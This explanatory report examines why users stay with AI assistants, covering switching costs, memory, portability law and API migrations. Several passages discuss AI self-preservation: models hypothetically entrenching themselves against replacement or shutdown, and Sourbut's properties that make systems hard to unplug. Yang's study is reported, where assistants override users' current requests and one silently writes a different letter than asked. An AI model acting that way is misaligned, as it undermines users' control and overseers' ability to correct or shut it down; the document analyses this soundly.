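# Developer-engineered stickiness as an explanation for AI lock-in

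## What has to be explained, and the competing explanations

AI lock-in occurs when a person, firm or government keeps using an AI product that it would leave if switching were free and effortless. The products are mostly assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Each is built on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to generate more. The company builds a service around the model, with accounts, a record of past conversations and links to other software. A few companies hold most of the market. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users in June 2026 and found that ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of them and Gemini for 25%. Observers disagree about why people stay. Some hold the companies responsible, some suspect the models themselves are the cause,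 and some think people stay because the products are good.

*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers who rely too heavily on companion chatbots (apps in which the user talks with a lasting simulated character), describes a user who became emotionally attached and kept renewing the paid plan "because losing access felt unbearable". The reason given is the pain of stopping, not the quality of the conversations, so someone in that position may well want to quit and still pay next month. Another user copied old conversations into a new account to continue with the same characters, but the researchers concluded that moving the data did not necessarily move the relationship.

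### What a user can be stuck to

The renewing customer may have been unable to give up that particular character, the company that ran it, or having an AI to talk to at all. People call all three "dependence", but a customer can easily have one without the others.

The narrowest attachment is to one model version, a fixed set of learned parameters that a company releases under a name and later withdraws. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in February 2026, and some users missed it so badly that they built imitations, according to *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026) describes a similar attachment among users of Chinese companion apps during a change in national regulation. These users distinguished access to an app from continued contact with one companion, and they judged a rebuilt companion by its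 vocabulary, tone and habits. "The loving words remained, but the responses no longer felt emotionally warm," one of them wrote. Others called the result "a copy" or "a stranger". They missed something somewhat broader than a set of parameters, including the stored history and features such as unprompted messages. But a company can remove all of that with an update while the customer's account stays open.

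Lock-in to a company survives a change of model, because a user who leaves loses their history, preferences and linked apps. In MacStories' *Claude's Chat History and App Integrations as a Form of Lock-In*, Federico Viticci praised the power and speed of OpenAI's GPT-5 but still found himself drifting towards Claude, because Claude could act inside Notion, Todoist and Spotify. He had begun to choose his other software by whether Claude could work with it. Lock-in also matters for safety, because a ranking of safer chatbots helps little if switching means losing everything the current one has stored, as *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) argues.

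People can depend on AI without being loyal to any one company. Someone may use three assistants and be willing to drop any of them, yet be unable to do a day's work without at least one. Zou found that about 43% of users deliberately send different kinds of task to different platforms, which economists call multihoming. These users have weak ties to any single company, but some may depend on AI more heavily than someone who has only used ChatGPT.

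Which remedy could work depends on the kind of lock-in. Keeping old versions available would help someone who misses GPT-4o but not someone whose files are stored with one company. The second person would benefit from being able to move their data, but that wouldn't help an office whose staff have forgotten how to work without AI.

Any explanation of lock-in has to allow for the many customers who leave. Mark Egan, Dominic Russel, Claire Shi and Vincent Yao studied American card payments to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI and found that paying customers often switch or cancel, according to a summary of their working paper in *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* (Nordqvist, 2026). Only 2.9% of the consumers in their baseline data were paying for any of these services in April 2026, so the finding covers a small and perhaps unusually alert group.

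### Three explanations

One explanation, and the subject of this report, is that developers engineer stickiness by choosing features of the product or business that make users less likely to leave. Examples would include an assistant that remembers its user, a connection that works with only one provider, a subscription bundled with office software, and a design that brings people back every day. Kantrowitz, in *I Spoke With Sam Altman*, an account of a December 2025 interview with OpenAI's chief executive, reports Altman's belief that people will get to know a bot, invest in it and stay. Of firms that connect their data to OpenAI, Altman said, "I expect that'll be pretty sticky too." (The interviewer, not Altman, described memory as a "moat.") The economist Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, gives precedents from other industries, noting that Gillette repeatedly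 redesigned its razors to keep other makers' blades from fitting and that Kodak tried to stop independent repair firms from servicing its photocopiers. However, a motive is weaker evidence than an effect, because a company can try to create stickiness and fail, which is one way to read the card data.

A rival explanation is that models entrench themselves, meaning that a model chooses its outputs because they make it harder to replace or switch off. A system that pursues almost any long task will tend to do better at it if it keeps running, so continued operation can become useful to it as a means, whatever its final goal. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes this argument but rightly adds that it does not follow that every capable AI must resist intervention. In an everyday product, entrenchment might look like code that only the same model can maintain,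 discouraging remarks about a competitor, or a show of hurt when the user says goodbye. Each of these also has an innocent reading, so the explanation is hard to confirm or rule out.

Another explanation is that people stay with a product because they find it useful. In Daring Fireball's *Allen Pike, Back in November* (2026), a post on a blog about Apple products, the writer says he uses ChatGPT rather than Claude because OpenAI's app looks and behaves like a proper Mac app and can attach a conversation to a document open in another program. He would stay even if switching were effortless, so by the definition above he is not locked in, however rarely he leaves. People like him could account for a large share of the apparent lock-in in usage figures. For AI as a whole, by contrast, usefulness is the most obvious reason why doing without it would hurt.

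Usefulness and stickiness overlap, and no definition will cleanly separate them. Varian observed in *High-Technology Industries and Market Structure* (2001) that Amazon's recommendations worked well for him because he had bought books there before, and that a new seller without that history would serve him worse. The store's record of his purchases both improved the service and gave him a reason to stay. An assistant's memory does the same for its users. A memory feature built to be sticky is therefore not necessarily a trick, and users' liking it does not show that the company had no such purpose.

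Screenshots that went viral in the autumn of 2026 fit several competing explanations, which shows how little a single output can settle. Users told ChatGPT that they were about to delete the app and posted its reply, often a farewell that drew on dates, events and small shared habits it had stored about them. *ChatGPT's 'fake goodbye' trend goes viral* (The News International, 2026) reports that one reply counted "roughly 900 instances of the word CHAT" in a user's history and that a single repost passed 14 million views. The creator Alexandra Cross captioned her video "How could I ever delete this app????" and later wrote that it was a TikTok trend. People who believe in engineered stickiness will point to the memory feature that supplied the details, while those who believe in entrenchment will see a model pleading to be kept. A sceptic will say that users enjoy asking for a touching goodbye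 and getting one.

### What agency has to mean

Telling entrenchment apart from stickiness requires knowing a little about training. After a model has learned to continue text, its developer usually has it produce many answers, which a scoring process rates, and an algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make highly rated answers more likely. The score, called the reward signal, may come from human raters, from a second model that imitates them, or from an automatic check such as whether a program runs. Nothing in this procedure requires the model to represent the score, itself, or its own future. If raters prefer warm answers, and warm answers also bring people back, training will produce a model that is good at keeping its users, although nobody planned this and protecting the model was not the reason for any answer.

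Showing that a model's outputs keep users from leaving is not enough to show agency. Entrenchment is a separate explanation only if the model produces those outputs because they protect its own position, so that it would produce something else if they did not, and only if this also happens where training did not reward such outputs. Without the first condition, a habit of flattery that had spread from rewarded conversations to unrewarded ones would count as self-protection. Without the second, a company that rewarded its model for return visits during training could blame the model for the resulting clinginess.

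This sense of agency requires neither consciousness nor malice, and Sienicki and Sienicki likewise warn that talk of machine hatred or ambition obscures the causal question. It is also quite different from agency as users perceive it. People in *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a study of how relationships with chatbots end, spoke of "upgrading her memory", as if the memory belonged to the companion and the company were an outside force doing violence to it. Their testimony is good evidence of how the product appears to users, but not of how the model arrives at its outputs.

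### The switching-cost rule

Economists were using switching costs to explain why customers stay with a seller long before AI assistants existed. In Klemperer's account, a switching cost arises whenever a buyer makes an investment specific to their current seller and would have to repeat it with a new one. His earlier paper, *Markets with Consumer Switching Costs* (1987), divides these costs into the effort of learning a new product, the trouble of the transaction, and "artificial" costs that firms impose, such as discounts for repeat purchase. A new assistant takes little effort to learn. Engadget's *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information* identifies moving the saved context as the main difficulty. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) lists the loss of tailored memory and the need to reteach preferences as costs of leaving, and adds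 that the cost is also psychological when the memory holds intimate disclosures.

The rule that follows is short. Let g be what a rival product would be worth to the user each month beyond the present one, T the number of months the advantage will last, and s the switching cost. The user stays when

g × T < s

Suppose a rival assistant is better by 5 dollars a month, after any difference in price, and the user expects that lead to last 12 months. Switching would then gain the user 60 dollars. But teaching the new assistant everything the old one has stored would take several tedious evenings, which the user values at 80 dollars. The user therefore stays with a product that he or she considers worse, which is lock-in in the strict sense.

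An import tool lowers the cost of switching. Anthropic's *Switch to Claude without starting over* promises a transfer by copy and paste in under a minute. Google followed in March 2026 with tools that import both a summary of the old assistant's memory and the full chat history, though not at first for users in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom or Switzerland. Sanglaji (2026) concedes in Google's announcement, *Make the switch*, that starting over with an assistant that doesn't know you "can feel daunting". Both companies are trying to win customers with these promises, so the example includes 10 dollars for checking and repairing the result. The gain of 60 now exceeds the cost, so the user switches.

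The duration T matters as much as the gain. If the leading companies overtake one another every few months, a three-month lead worth 5 dollars a month comes to 15 dollars, which justifies a move that costs 10 dollars but not one that costs 80. Users also act on their own estimate of s, which may be wrong. In Tom's Guide's *I quit ChatGPT* (2026), a reporter who tested a move decided that the once "insurmountable" cost was "mostly psychological". Someone who believes the cost is 80 dollars when it is really 10 will stay, even if no engineer did anything to create that belief.

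For the company, the rule measures how much worse its product can be without losing customers. With a switching cost of 80 dollars and a horizon of a year, the incumbent can fall short of its rival by up to 6.67 dollars a month. With a switching cost of 10 dollars, it can fall short by only 83 cents a month.

Whether firms end up richer for it is less clear than the popular picture suggests. Shapiro and Varian (1998), in *Switching Costs*, work through a market of many identical internet providers, in which a newcomer tempts customers with a discount d on the first month. A customer moves if d is greater than s. (The notes print the inequality the wrong way round, but their prose has it right.) Competition pushes the discount up until it equals s. Firms then recover it through a monthly price a little above their cost c:

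p = c + s × r / (1 + r)

where r is the monthly interest rate. With s at 80 dollars and r at 1%, the markup is about 79 cents a month, which is simply interest on the discount. The customer gets the whole sum at the start and pays it back slowly, and the provider makes no profit on the deal. Varian gives the homely version, the cheap printer with its expensive cartridges, and notes that people who print very little do well out of it.

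The result depends on perfect competition for new customers. Farrell and Klemperer's long survey of the field, *Coordination and Lock-In*, stresses the lucrative power a vendor has over buyers once they are locked in. Klemperer reports that in most theoretical models, switching costs raise profits and lower welfare. He also admits that in 2005 there was little convincing empirical evidence for this, only some laboratory results that pointed the same way. Companies therefore have an economic reason to engineer stickiness, but no guarantee that it will be profitable.

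### Switching cost and shutdown cost

Switching cost concerns moving from one provider to another. Shutdown cost is what a user loses by doing without AI altogether. If the present assistant is worth 60 dollars a month to the same user, compared with having none, a year without AI would cost them 720 dollars. The import tool cuts the switching cost from 80 dollars to 10 but doesn't change the shutdown cost. Once the user has moved to the better rival, a year without AI would cost 780 dollars, because the rival is worth more to them.

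A market could therefore have no lock-in to any one provider and still leave its users unable to give up AI. Data portability rules, the standard answer to lock-in, only make it easier to switch providers. For a single person, giving up AI may be a nuisance. A hospital or tax office may no longer have the staff to work without it. Across a whole society, this dependence can become part of what some writers call gradual disempowerment, in which humans slowly lose control over decisions.

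### Why systems become hard to unplug

Oliver Sourbut's 2023 essay *Can't we just unplug it?* addresses shutdown. Officials at the British Foreign Office had asked him whether one could simply unplug an AI that became dangerous. He answered with six properties, any one of which, if strong enough, can make any kind of system hard to turn off, and he drew most of his examples from outside computing. A system may gain power too fast for anyone to react, like a flash flood, or without anyone noticing, like a coup. It may be robust, with no single point of failure. People may depend on it, as they do on large banks, so that removing it causes collateral damage. It may defend itself. It may also expand, by copying itself or by growing as an invasive species does.

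In Sourbut's account, dependence makes shutdown less attractive to the people who would have to order it, and gives others, whose livelihood or comfort is at stake, a reason to resist the order. This raises the question of who "we" are when people ask "can't we just" shut AI down.

He then asks who has an incentive to produce each property. Developers have a clear incentive to make their systems robust, and more or less the same incentive for rapidity and dependence, at least while they compete for market share. Their motives are mixed for imperceptibility, defence and expansion, but a system itself would have a definite incentive to acquire these three. He expected them mostly to come later, with far more capable AI. He expected the first real obstacles to unplugging to come from dependence, with emotional dependence perhaps mattering as much as economic dependence, and so he saw large risks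 in letting people perceive AI systems as pets, friends or partners. The customer who could not bear to lose access fits that forecast, though the case involves only one subscription.

The essay is an argument from incentives without measurements, and it needs some adjustment before it applies to lock-in. Sourbut's "dependence" is a shutdown cost, but competition for market share rewards a switching cost much more directly. If OpenAI makes ChatGPT hard to leave for Gemini, it keeps the customer, but if it makes people generally unable to do without AI, Google and Anthropic share the benefit. A company therefore has most reason to build dependence on its own product, and dependence on AI in general may grow mainly because the products are useful.

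His division of incentives is also looser than it appears. He notes that any system or its designer would find all these properties attractive, and people's reliance on a model would make it safer from shutdown and its maker richer. Evidence that people depend on a model therefore does not show whether the model or its maker produced that dependence.

The interests of a company and its model diverge when a new version replaces an old one. The company generally wants customers to move to the new version, since running old ones costs money. A model that protected its own position would produce outputs that kept users where they were, if "position" means that version and not the whole product line. Steering users away from a competitor would serve both the company and the model, but the developer has little reason to build a model that steers users away from its successor. Self-entrenchment,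 if it exists, should therefore be easiest to see in that second behavior.

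## Memory: how stored context raises the cost of leaving

A language model's parameters don't change during a conversation, so the model alone carries nothing from one chat to the next. The feature companies sell as memory is separate software that saves text about the user and adds some of it to the model's input in later chats. Because this text is stored outside the model, a competitor's model could in principle use it just as well. Whether memory keeps people from leaving depends on how much of the assistant's usefulness comes from the saved text and how easily they can take it with them.

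### From a remark to a stored entry

OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* gives the example of a user who mentions liking Thai food and some weeks later asks, "What should I have for lunch?" The answer may take the earlier remark into account, but only if something picked it out of a long chat and kept it.

ChatGPT saves information about users in two ways. In the older one, the model can call a tool named "bio" during a conversation to write a short entry, either because the user asked or because the remark looks useful for later. In the newer one, a background process known as "dreaming" goes through past chats and picks out useful information, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*. This produces a running summary of the user instead of a list of separate entries. Depending on plan and region, ChatGPT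 can also draw on custom instructions, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*.

When the user writes again, the software looks for stored details that seem relevant and adds them to the text the model receives. It does not search the whole history for every answer. Users can read and correct the summary, but OpenAI acknowledges that the summary may leave details out, and that the sources listed under an answer may not show everything that shaped it. Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete an entry saved from it.

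With the user's permission, Gemini uses Gmail, Photos and Search history as well as past Gemini chats. In Sanglaji's example, Gemini plans a trip to Barcelona around the neighbourhood the user chose in an earlier chat about hotels. Claude also recalls information from past conversations, and its users can download their raw data.

Users rarely ask for this context to be saved. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,050 ChatGPT memory entries from 80 regular users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who requested their own data under European law and donated it to the researchers. Only 84 entries, about 4%, followed an explicit request, and ChatGPT saved the rest unasked. The researchers identified requests by searching for phrases such as "remember" and "note that", so they will have missed some that users worded differently, but hardly enough to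 change the result.

They also found that 52% of the entries contained psychological information, such as the user's desires, beliefs or feelings. One entry recorded a fear of failure over major career decisions. Some of the same entries were among the 28% that held personal data as European law defines it, and 7% of all entries held data in the specially protected categories, most often about health. OpenAI's stated policy is that ChatGPT should not save sensitive information unless the user asks. The percentages are approximate because GPT-4o assigned the labels, and it agreed with human annotators 74% of the time on a sample of the legal categories. The result on accuracy was better for OpenAI, with 84% of the entries resting directly on what the user had said.

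Dash and colleagues interpret the 96% as a shift of agency from the user to the system. The model made each call to the tool, but OpenAI built the tool, allowed the model to use it unasked and decided what counts as useful. The steady growth of the stored record is therefore a product choice, and it doesn't require a model that is trying to make itself hard to replace.

### What a leaver loses

When OpenAI launched memory in February 2024, it said the feature "saves you from having to repeat information". By April 2025, Altman was writing about systems that "get to know you over your life". Gaertner's *A Durable Synthesis of You* (2026) traces this change in sales language across the industry. The modest 2024 claim also fairly describes what makes switching harder, since users would have to repeat that information to a new assistant.

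A small calculation shows how large that cost might be. Let v be what a full memory adds to the assistant's value each month, and k the number of months a new assistant needs to learn as much through ordinary use. If it learns at a steady pace, the user is missing half of v on average over that period, so the loss is

v × k / 2

With v at 10 dollars and k at four months, the loss is 20 dollars, which is part of the switching cost s in the rule for when a user stays. An import tool that carries over half the memory on the first day cuts the loss to 5 dollars, because the new assistant starts with half the gap and closes it in half the time.

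Better memory technology raises v, but it also lowers k if the rival has it too. According to OpenAI figures cited by Windows Report, ChatGPT's factual recall rose from 67.9% to 82.8% between 2025 and 2026, and its adherence to users' preferences rose from 55.3% to 71.3%. By those figures, someone who left in 2026 gave up a memory that still failed to follow more than a quarter of users' preferences.

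The calculation leaves out whatever a new assistant would never relearn. A user will soon mention her diet again, but she will probably not repeat the reasons she gave two years ago for turning down a job. If those reasons matter to her next decision, switching assistants causes a permanent loss.

### The claim that memory binds people

Some writers think users lose far more by leaving than a few tedious evenings. In *Protocols and Power*, Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025) argue that as models become interchangeable, the big platforms are rebuilding their defences around context, the "sticky" data about users and projects. Brcic (2025) goes further in *The Memory Wars*, calling memory the most potent lock-in mechanism yet created. He expects an assistant's value to grow more than proportionally with the depth of its memory, an effect he calls "Network Effect 2.0".

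The argument is based on an analogy with telephone networks, whose value is said to grow with the number of possible pairs of subscribers. By the same reasoning, doubling an assistant's memory from 100 facts to 200 would roughly quadruple its value, because the number of possible pairs rises from 4,950 to 19,900. But pairs of subscribers matter because any subscriber may want to call any other, and most facts about a person are unrelated to each other. Knowing that a user likes Thai food is no more useful when the assistant also knows the name of the user's sister. Facts also go out of date. Brcic's evidence is that he came to prefer the assistant with which he had the longest history, and he says that the growth curve still needs measuring.

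Google DeepMind has tested a related claim, that memory makes people feel closer to an assistant and rely on it more. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with preregistered main analyses. Participants were paid to talk with a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes on each of five consecutive days, and the analysis included 992 of them. For one group, the software added a summary of all earlier conversations to the model's instructions every day, much as commercial memory does. A second group's chatbot received a summary of a questionnaire that the participant had filled in beforehand, and the control group's chatbot started afresh each time.

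Participants rated the chatbot with memory as more personalised than the control version, by 0.67 standard deviations, but they didn't feel closer to it. Closeness rose from day to day at about the same rate in every group, and the average score was 4.18 with memory and 4.16 without. After the last session, participants listed unusual uses for a household object with the chatbot's help, and some of its suggestions were impossible. The memory group accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than the control group did, but it accepted slightly more of the plausible ones, a difference of 0.17 standard deviations. That result was exploratory, with no correction for multiple comparisons, and accepting a plausible suggestion does little harm.

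The exploratory result on personal disclosure may be more interesting for lock-in. In every group, participants put more personal information into their messages as the days went on, but the count rose slightly faster in the memory group. They did not report deeper or more intimate conversations. If the effect is real, memory helps build the record that makes leaving harder, without people noticing. The effect was tiny, though, and could not add up to much over five days.

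The null result on closeness deserves some weight because the trial was large and had a control group. A four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues likewise found no effect of memory on how much an assistant appealed to people. But Akbulut and colleagues sized their sample to detect differences of about 0.3 standard deviations, so they could have missed smaller ones. They also assigned the topics, and no participant had months of their own plans and worries stored in the system. Google has a commercial interest in memory being harmless, although the preregistration limits how much that interest could have affected the main results.

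More fundamentally, a trial of this kind measures attachment, not how hard it is to leave. A person can feel no attachment to a chatbot and still find it hard to move the context stored in it. Nobody in the trial had to give up a chatbot or choose between it and a rival, so the results neither support nor contradict Brcic's claims about switching. He suggests better measures, including the time a user needs to reach the same performance on a new platform and the share of users who stay with and without memory.

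Researchers could also offer long-standing users money to switch assistants for a few months, and transfer the full history for a random half of them. The difference in how much money the two halves demanded would be the part of the switching cost that comes from stored context.

### When the stored picture gets in the way

A long history can also make an assistant worse. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) examines cases in which an assistant gives its accumulated picture of the user priority over the user's current request, which Yang calls "relational schema lock-in". This can make the history less valuable to the user, but it isn't lock-in in the economic sense, since the user may be free to leave.

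In one experiment, six models each discussed an employee's dismissal with a simulated executive over ten rounds. The executive then asked for a letter that contradicted the position they had reached, such as an offer to rehire the employee. The models produced a usable letter in 197 of 270 runs, but results varied widely. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 4 of its 45 runs and GPT-5.5 in all 45. Of the 197 letters, 71 contained changes the executive had not requested. When Yang gave five of the models the same requests with no history, they wrote all 130 letters. The refusals therefore came from the earlier conversation rather than a general reluctance about the subject.

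Yang then gave 360 people a simulated investment and an assistant whose replies he had written in advance. They first argued for the investment, then decided to withdraw and asked for a cancellation letter. For 60 of them, the assistant wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, without pointing out the difference, and 45 (75%) sent it. That figure overstates how many the letter misled, because 34 of the 45 said afterwards that they wanted suspension, and 43% of people whose assistant had simply complied also ended up preferring it. The other 11 sent a letter that contradicted what they still said they wanted. The 60 as a group rated their assistant as no more inclined to question them than people with the compliant assistant rated theirs.

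These histories built up within a single long chat, and Yang cautions against assuming that the same holds for memory that persists between chats. If it does, the users with the longest records may have the most reason to want a clean start. In one report he collected, an engineering student said an assistant refused a question about electrical components when the student was logged in but answered it in detail when signed out.

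### Carrying the memory out

Anthropic's import tool, released in March 2026, relies on the old assistant to export the user's memories. The user copies a prompt, pastes it into ChatGPT or another rival, and pastes the reply into Claude. According to Rosa Del Mar's news digest *Data Portability And Memory Export Intent* (2026), the prompt asks for every stored memory in a single block, with dates where available and nothing summarised or omitted. This includes personal details, projects and goals, tools, preferences, past corrections, and instructions about the style of answers.

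Google's tool for memories works the same way but uses its own prompt. A separate tool accepts a ZIP file of old conversations, which users can search and continue in Gemini. At launch, Google did not support business accounts or users under 18, so the organisations with the most stored work had to transfer it by other means.

The paste method is weak because the company the user is leaving supplies the text. Anthropic can ask for every entry word for word, but it can't check that it got them. ChatGPT's official export doesn't solve this either, because it contains the conversations but not the saved entries, according to MemoryPlugin, which sells a tool for carrying memory between assistants. Dash and colleagues could recover entries from the donated files only because the conversation record includes the model's messages to the "bio" tool. A summary that ChatGPT compiles in the background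 may leave no such trace.

Some efforts to standardise stored context are under way. The Data Transfer Initiative, which develops portability tools with company partners, worked with the AI firm Inflection on a common format for conversation histories. The Initiative's *A turning point for AI portability* (2026) welcomes Anthropic's experiment and expresses hope, but not certainty, that companies will keep letting users download raw data as well. *Memory Belongs to the User* (Kryvoblotskyi, Stulova and Hamolia, 2026) proposes an open standard for the memories themselves, which each vendor now stores in its own incompatible format.

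Privacy concerns can also discourage users from leaving, even when tools make moving faster. A user who moves a whole history hands it to a second company, under that company's terms, including its rules on training. *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* describes Selective Memory, an autumn 2026 tool from the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital-rights group, that addresses this problem. It reads an exported ChatGPT or Claude file on the user's own computer and uses simple keyword and pattern rules to flag conversations that may be sensitive, such as those about health, money or location. The user decides what to keep and what to black out, then saves a clean file for the new service. For now, users must install the programming language Python and review conversations one by one, and the group calls the tool a demonstration meant to prompt the big companies to act. *Tech and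 Social Cohesion* warns that in conflict zones, a readable archive of everything a person has told an AI could be dangerous at a checkpoint.

### What European law covers

Under the right to portability in Article 20 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can obtain the personal data they gave a company in a reusable form and have it sent directly to another company. Obtaining the data works reasonably well, since most services offer some kind of download. With few exceptions, direct transfer is still a work in progress, and the Data Transfer Initiative doubts that technical difficulty is still the reason.

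The right covers data that the user provided and data that the service observed about them, but not data that the system inferred or generated (The AI Downside, *Can You Get Your Data Out of an AI Tool?*, 2026). It therefore plainly covers the user's messages in a transcript, but often not the assistant's answers. Memory entries can be either provided or inferred data. "Likes Thai food" restates what the user said, and since Dash and colleagues found most entries well grounded in users' own words, many could count as provided data. A fear of failure that the software has pieced together from a dozen conversations looks much more like an inference. A new assistant would take longest to reach such conclusions by itself, so the law gives the least protection to the part of memory that is hardest to replace.

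Europeans have a broader right to see their data. Article 15 entitles them to a copy of the personal data that a company processes about them, and participants in the ChatGPT memory study used this right. It doesn't oblige anyone to deliver that copy to a competitor. Neither right requires a company to provide a convenient export button, which The AI Downside describes as a product decision.

Google's import tools at first left out some people, including those who hold these rights. The Open Markets Institute and others have asked the European Commission to bring chatbots under the Digital Markets Act, which places extra duties on the largest platforms.

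### How much of the barrier is left

One argument that memory is no longer much of a barrier is that it is text, and if users can copy it from one assistant to another, it holds only those who don't know they can. Google accepts chat transcripts, and a rival that has them may not even need the old memory entries. Dash and colleagues trained openly available models to imitate ChatGPT's memory-writing, and the entries these models wrote were about 60% similar in meaning to the real ones. The researchers also estimated that drawing memories from every message, instead of the few that ChatGPT chose, would reveal even more about the user. The transcripts therefore contain more about the user than the memory does.

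However, the pasted text leaves out much of what makes an assistant convenient. ChatGPT lets users confine memory to a single project, and it can't use conversations from that project in chats outside it. A consultant with a separate project for each of eight clients would have to run the export prompt eight times, then rebuild the projects and their files in the new assistant. The export also doesn't transfer what the user has learned about phrasing requests so that the old assistant gets them right.

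Even with a perfect copy of the stored context, the new assistant would not respond like the old one. Yang gave six models the same scripted history, and they handled the user's next request very differently. This is probably why the companion-app user who copied old conversations into a new account did not get the relationship back. However, customers who stay can suffer the same loss when a company replaces its model, so the loss isn't always a reason to stay.

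The difficulty that memory adds to leaving therefore varies widely between users. With the import tools, someone with thirty saved facts and no projects can switch in a few minutes, plus a little checking. The consultant still faces a week of irritating work, mostly because of the projects and files. But even the easy switch depends on the goodwill of the company being left. Google, Meta and Anthropic have good reason to build importers, and less reason to make their own exports complete. The paste method works only as long as the old assistant answers the prompt in full.

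## Proprietary integrations: stored state, interfaces and agent software

A firm that builds on a language model usually has far more to move than a page of saved memories when it changes provider. Its programmers reach the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Many of them build agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps using software tools. The software around the model, called the harness, runs those steps, supplies the tools, keeps the files and enforces the permissions. The firm has to move or replace all of this while its business continues.

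### What ties an agent to its provider

Programmers rewrite prompts, the written instructions that tell a model what to do, many times in response to one model's mistakes, adding warnings and examples. Any model will accept these prompts because they are plain text, but much of the effort may be wasted on a model that makes different mistakes. This switching cost arises even if nobody at the provider plans it.

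Some firms also pay for fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on the firm's own examples. If the model is closed, the provider keeps the resulting parameters and the firm can only rent them, but the firm still has its examples and can use them to train another model. If the model is open-weight, meaning anyone may download its parameters, the firm can keep the fine-tuned parameters too.

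An agent also needs a record of what it has done so far, which programmers call its state. With OpenAI's current interface, the Responses API, a firm can leave this record on OpenAI's servers and send only the identifier of the previous response, or it can keep the record itself and send it back with each request. The record includes the model's reasoning, which is the working text it generates before it answers. OpenAI encrypts the reasoning, so a firm that keeps the record cannot read that part or give it to another company's model. *How Frontier Labs Are Building Subtle Developer Lock-In*, an article from Mozilla.ai, reports that Anthropic and Google also encrypt their models' reasoning. A firm that switches providers can write a plain-text handover, which preserves the conclusions but not the reasoning behind them.

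Keeping the reasoning can improve results substantially. The same article cites OpenAI's scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. When OpenAI turned on stored reasoning and automatic compression of long conversations, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output. A firm that avoids these settings so it can switch providers more easily could get much worse results. However, the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain the firm could get from a well-kept plain-text record instead. Mozilla.ai also develops Otari, an open-source tool for managing models, so it benefits if developers worry about lock-in. Encryption also has a purpose besides retaining customers, since readable reasoning would help competitors train their own models.

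Hidden reasoning keeps a firm with a provider only until the tasks in progress are finished. If an agent settles each insurance claim within two weeks, the insurer can leave open claims with the old provider, send new ones to the new provider and close the old account two weeks later. Memory that persists from one task to the next makes switching harder. Mozilla.ai reports that providers increasingly build such memory into their interfaces, where developers can't easily search it, edit it or export particular facts.

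The harness also ties customers to a provider, though more subtly. According to Mozilla.ai, the leading companies train their models heavily for use in their own harnesses, and the models often do worse in generic ones. Firms therefore have good reason to adopt the provider's harness, and over time they connect their databases, access rights and files to it. This makes the product stickier, but training a model in the software customers will use is also sensible engineering.

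Staff also get used to one model. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, describes how users learn by trial and error which prompts work badly and which answers need checking. She expects people to keep checking for the old model's mistakes after a switch, while the new one makes different mistakes. The heaviest users have the most to relearn because they have built the most customised ways of working.

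### The retirement of the Assistants API

Firms can face some of these costs without changing provider. OpenAI's Assistants API let developers create an "assistant", which combined a model, instructions and tools, and it stored each conversation on OpenAI's servers as a "thread". OpenAI shut the interface down on 26 August 2026, after about a year's notice. *Migration Guide for Assistants API to Responses API is now available* (vb, 2025) pointed developers to the announcement on 28 August 2025. In the meantime OpenAI added no new features or models to the old interface, according to its email to customers. A user of the business software Zoho posted the email as *Deprecation Notice* and asked what it meant for people who relied on the integration and what they should do.

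According to OpenAI's *Assistants migration guide*, assistants become "prompts", which developers can create only in OpenAI's web dashboard. Threads become "conversations", which can hold tool calls and their results as well as messages. Runs, which worked in the background while the program kept checking whether they had finished, become "responses", and the developer's own code now manages the repeated calls to tools. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, told customers they would have to rewrite their agents and supplied a search of their usage logs to find calls to the old interface, "even for workloads you may have forgotten about".

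Some firms lost data in the retirement, in addition to the labour it required. The command that fetched old threads no longer works, and OpenAI tells developers to use the messages their own applications have stored. A firm that relied on OpenAI's copy and didn't download it in time can no longer retrieve those conversations through the API, even if it remains a customer. Developers who used the older Chat Completions interface were safer from this loss because they had to manage the conversation state themselves, as OpenAI's *Migrate to the Responses API* notes.

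OpenAI is now retiring the reusable prompts that replaced assistants, so a firm that quickly followed the suggested route may have to rewrite its agent twice.

A forced migration is an odd way to lock customers in, because it reduces the advantage of staying. Suppose that moving to OpenAI's new interface takes a firm 40 days of work and moving to a competitor takes 100. Before the old interface is retired, leaving takes 100 more days of work than staying. When it is retired, the difference falls to 60. A company that cared only about retention would avoid giving its customers a reason to consider competitors. The new interface may still be stickier once they have moved, since it can store more of an agent's work than the old one did.

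### Standard connections for tools

Open standards make some of these pieces easier to move. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in 2024, provides a common format for describing tools and a common way for harnesses to call them. Without a standard, a firm that wants to use six tools with three harnesses might need 18 connectors, one for each pairing. With MCP, it needs six connectors, one for each tool, and each harness needs to support the protocol once, for a total of nine pieces of work. The harness makers will usually do their part.

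OpenAI lists MCP among the features of its Responses API, so a firm can connect the same tool to models from two rival companies. This weakens the idea that providers want every part of their products to be exclusive. A provider loses some control when customers can take their tools elsewhere, but it also gains access to tools already built for its competitors.

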